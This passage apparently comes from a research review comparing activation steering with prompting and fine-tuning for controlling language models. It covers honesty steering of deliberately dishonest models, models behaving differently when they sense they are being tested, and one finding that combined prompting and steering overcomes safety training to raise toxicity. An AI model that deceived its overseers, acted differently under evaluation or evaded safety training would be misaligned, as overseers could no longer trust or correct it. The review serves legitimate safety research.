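Prompting and steering can also work together. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested each alone and both together on summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tried to control topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity in 13 Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed the steering vectors as differences in mean activations, using 100 pairs of texts.

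Steering was often stronger than prompting in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, news summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that encouraged optimism. Steering with the neutral prompt raised the average to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equally strong.

Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, but strong steering damaged it. The models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that the article did not mention. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. In larger models, this happened only with stronger steering.

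Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control and the best trade-off between control and quality. In Gemma 3 12B, an encouraging prompt plus steering at strength 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to reach the same level, because the prompt already shifts sentiment. But adding a prompt can reduce quality if the steering strength stays the same, so the benefit depends on lowering the strength. Sprejer and colleagues found a similar benefit from adding a prompt to Auto Steer in Llama 3.1 8B.

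Combining prompting with steering can also overcome safety training. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, toxicity rose sharply at moderate steering strengths only when the prompt also encouraged it. A safety test that tries prompts and steering vectors only separately would miss this effect.

These results seem to conflict with SteerScope, where difference-in-means steering was much weaker than prompting. The tasks may explain this, because sentiment and readability affect a whole text and may suit a single direction, while SteerScope's concepts are narrower. SteerScope's main baseline also used a separate prompt for each concept, whereas Braun and colleagues added short directives to a standard prompt. They did not test fine-tuning or refusal.

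### When steering has an advantage

The clearest advantage of steering is that a developer can raise its strength gradually and stop when the side effects become too large, whereas rewording a prompt has less predictable effects. Despite their overall result, Yang and colleagues value steering because it can reach settings with very high efficacy. But weight changes can be adjustable too. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) used 800 pairs of template sentences to train an adapter whose effect reverses when its setting changes from +1 to −1. The adapter scored 6.9 times as high as prompting on a test of moral dilemmas in Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, and prompting tends to be weakest in small models.

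The second advantage of steering is that some methods need little data. With only 24 examples per concept, A-PSR improved SteerScope's combined score for expression, relevance and fluency by 0.91 points in the 9B model, while LoRA improved it by 0.09. Difference in means, the simplest steering method, gained only 0.21. Prompt Steering gained 1.06 without any training examples. A shortage of data is therefore a reason to choose steering over fine-tuning, but not over prompting.

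Steering is also easy to reverse, which makes it useful for experiments and temporary fixes. Deleting a prompt or removing a LoRA add-on is just as easy, so reversibility is mainly an advantage over full SFT. A practical drawback of steering is that fast software for running models is often designed on the assumption that nothing will alter the activations partway through. Sun and colleagues give this as one reason to turn steering vectors into weight edits.

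The best argument for steering is that it might work when a model doesn't follow its instructions. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that asking a deceptive model to be honest may not work, but changing its activations might. It adds that developers may have only one example of a rare harmful behaviour, which is too few to compute a difference in means.

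Honesty steering provides some evidence for this argument. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* covers the same MASK and Among Us tests as Herbster and colleagues, and also reports results for models made dishonest by training. After fine-tuning on a narrow task had made a model broadly misaligned, steering raised its honesty from 46.2% to 79.4%. On AuditBench, which uses deliberately dishonest models, steering raised the discovery rate from 40% to 85%. Prompting may still be the better tool where developers control the prompt. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B was more honest with an honest system prompt than when steering had to counteract a malicious one.

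### What AI laboratories have found in their own models

Google DeepMind researchers tried steering Gemini 1.5, and Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja called the result largely negative. They used BiDPO, which trains a vector so that adding it makes correct answers more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. But in the first version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% and mostly preserved the model's capabilities.

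Steering lost its advantage on an updated version of Gemini 1.5 because the alternatives had improved. The model had become much better at learning from its prompt. Steering raised its accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA from 75% to 92.6%, but putting 256 example questions in the prompt gave 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. The steering vectors also made free-form answers slightly worse. Turner and Kurzeja doubted that TruthfulQA measures factual accuracy well, and they remained optimistic about conditional steering.

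In November 2025, Anthropic compared ways of making models honest, using a range of models trained to be dishonest (*Alignment Science Blog*). Fine-tuning and prompting did better than steering vectors, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of safety research. This suggests that steering isn't always needed to make a dishonest model honest, although models trained to be dishonest for an experiment may respond to prompts more readily than a model that became deceptive by itself.

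Both laboratories' findings support SteerScope's conclusion that simple alternatives are hard to beat, and the Gemini result suggests that this isn't limited to small open models. Braun and colleagues also found that prompting improves more with scale than steering does. There is much less evidence about side effects. The published results for Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, don't measure harmful compliance or over-refusal, so they can't show whether a truth vector weakens refusal in a large commercial model as it did in Llama 3 8B. Side effects might be milder in larger models, since their summaries stayed coherent under stronger steering, but Steer2Edit reduced utility in a 70-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't prevent damage.

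Laboratories also steer their models to study them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering features in Claude 3 Sonnet could reduce social bias. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that steering one concept can change others. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic also used steering before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, to investigate the model's awareness that it was being tested. Prompting is poorly suited to this because telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it suspect that it is.

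In such an experiment, side effects can distort the conclusion even if no user sees the steered model. Suppose a model behaves worse after steering reduces its awareness of being tested. It may have behaved well because of that awareness, or the steering may have disrupted its refusals directly, as random vectors did in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. Steering with random vectors of the same strength would help distinguish the two explanations.
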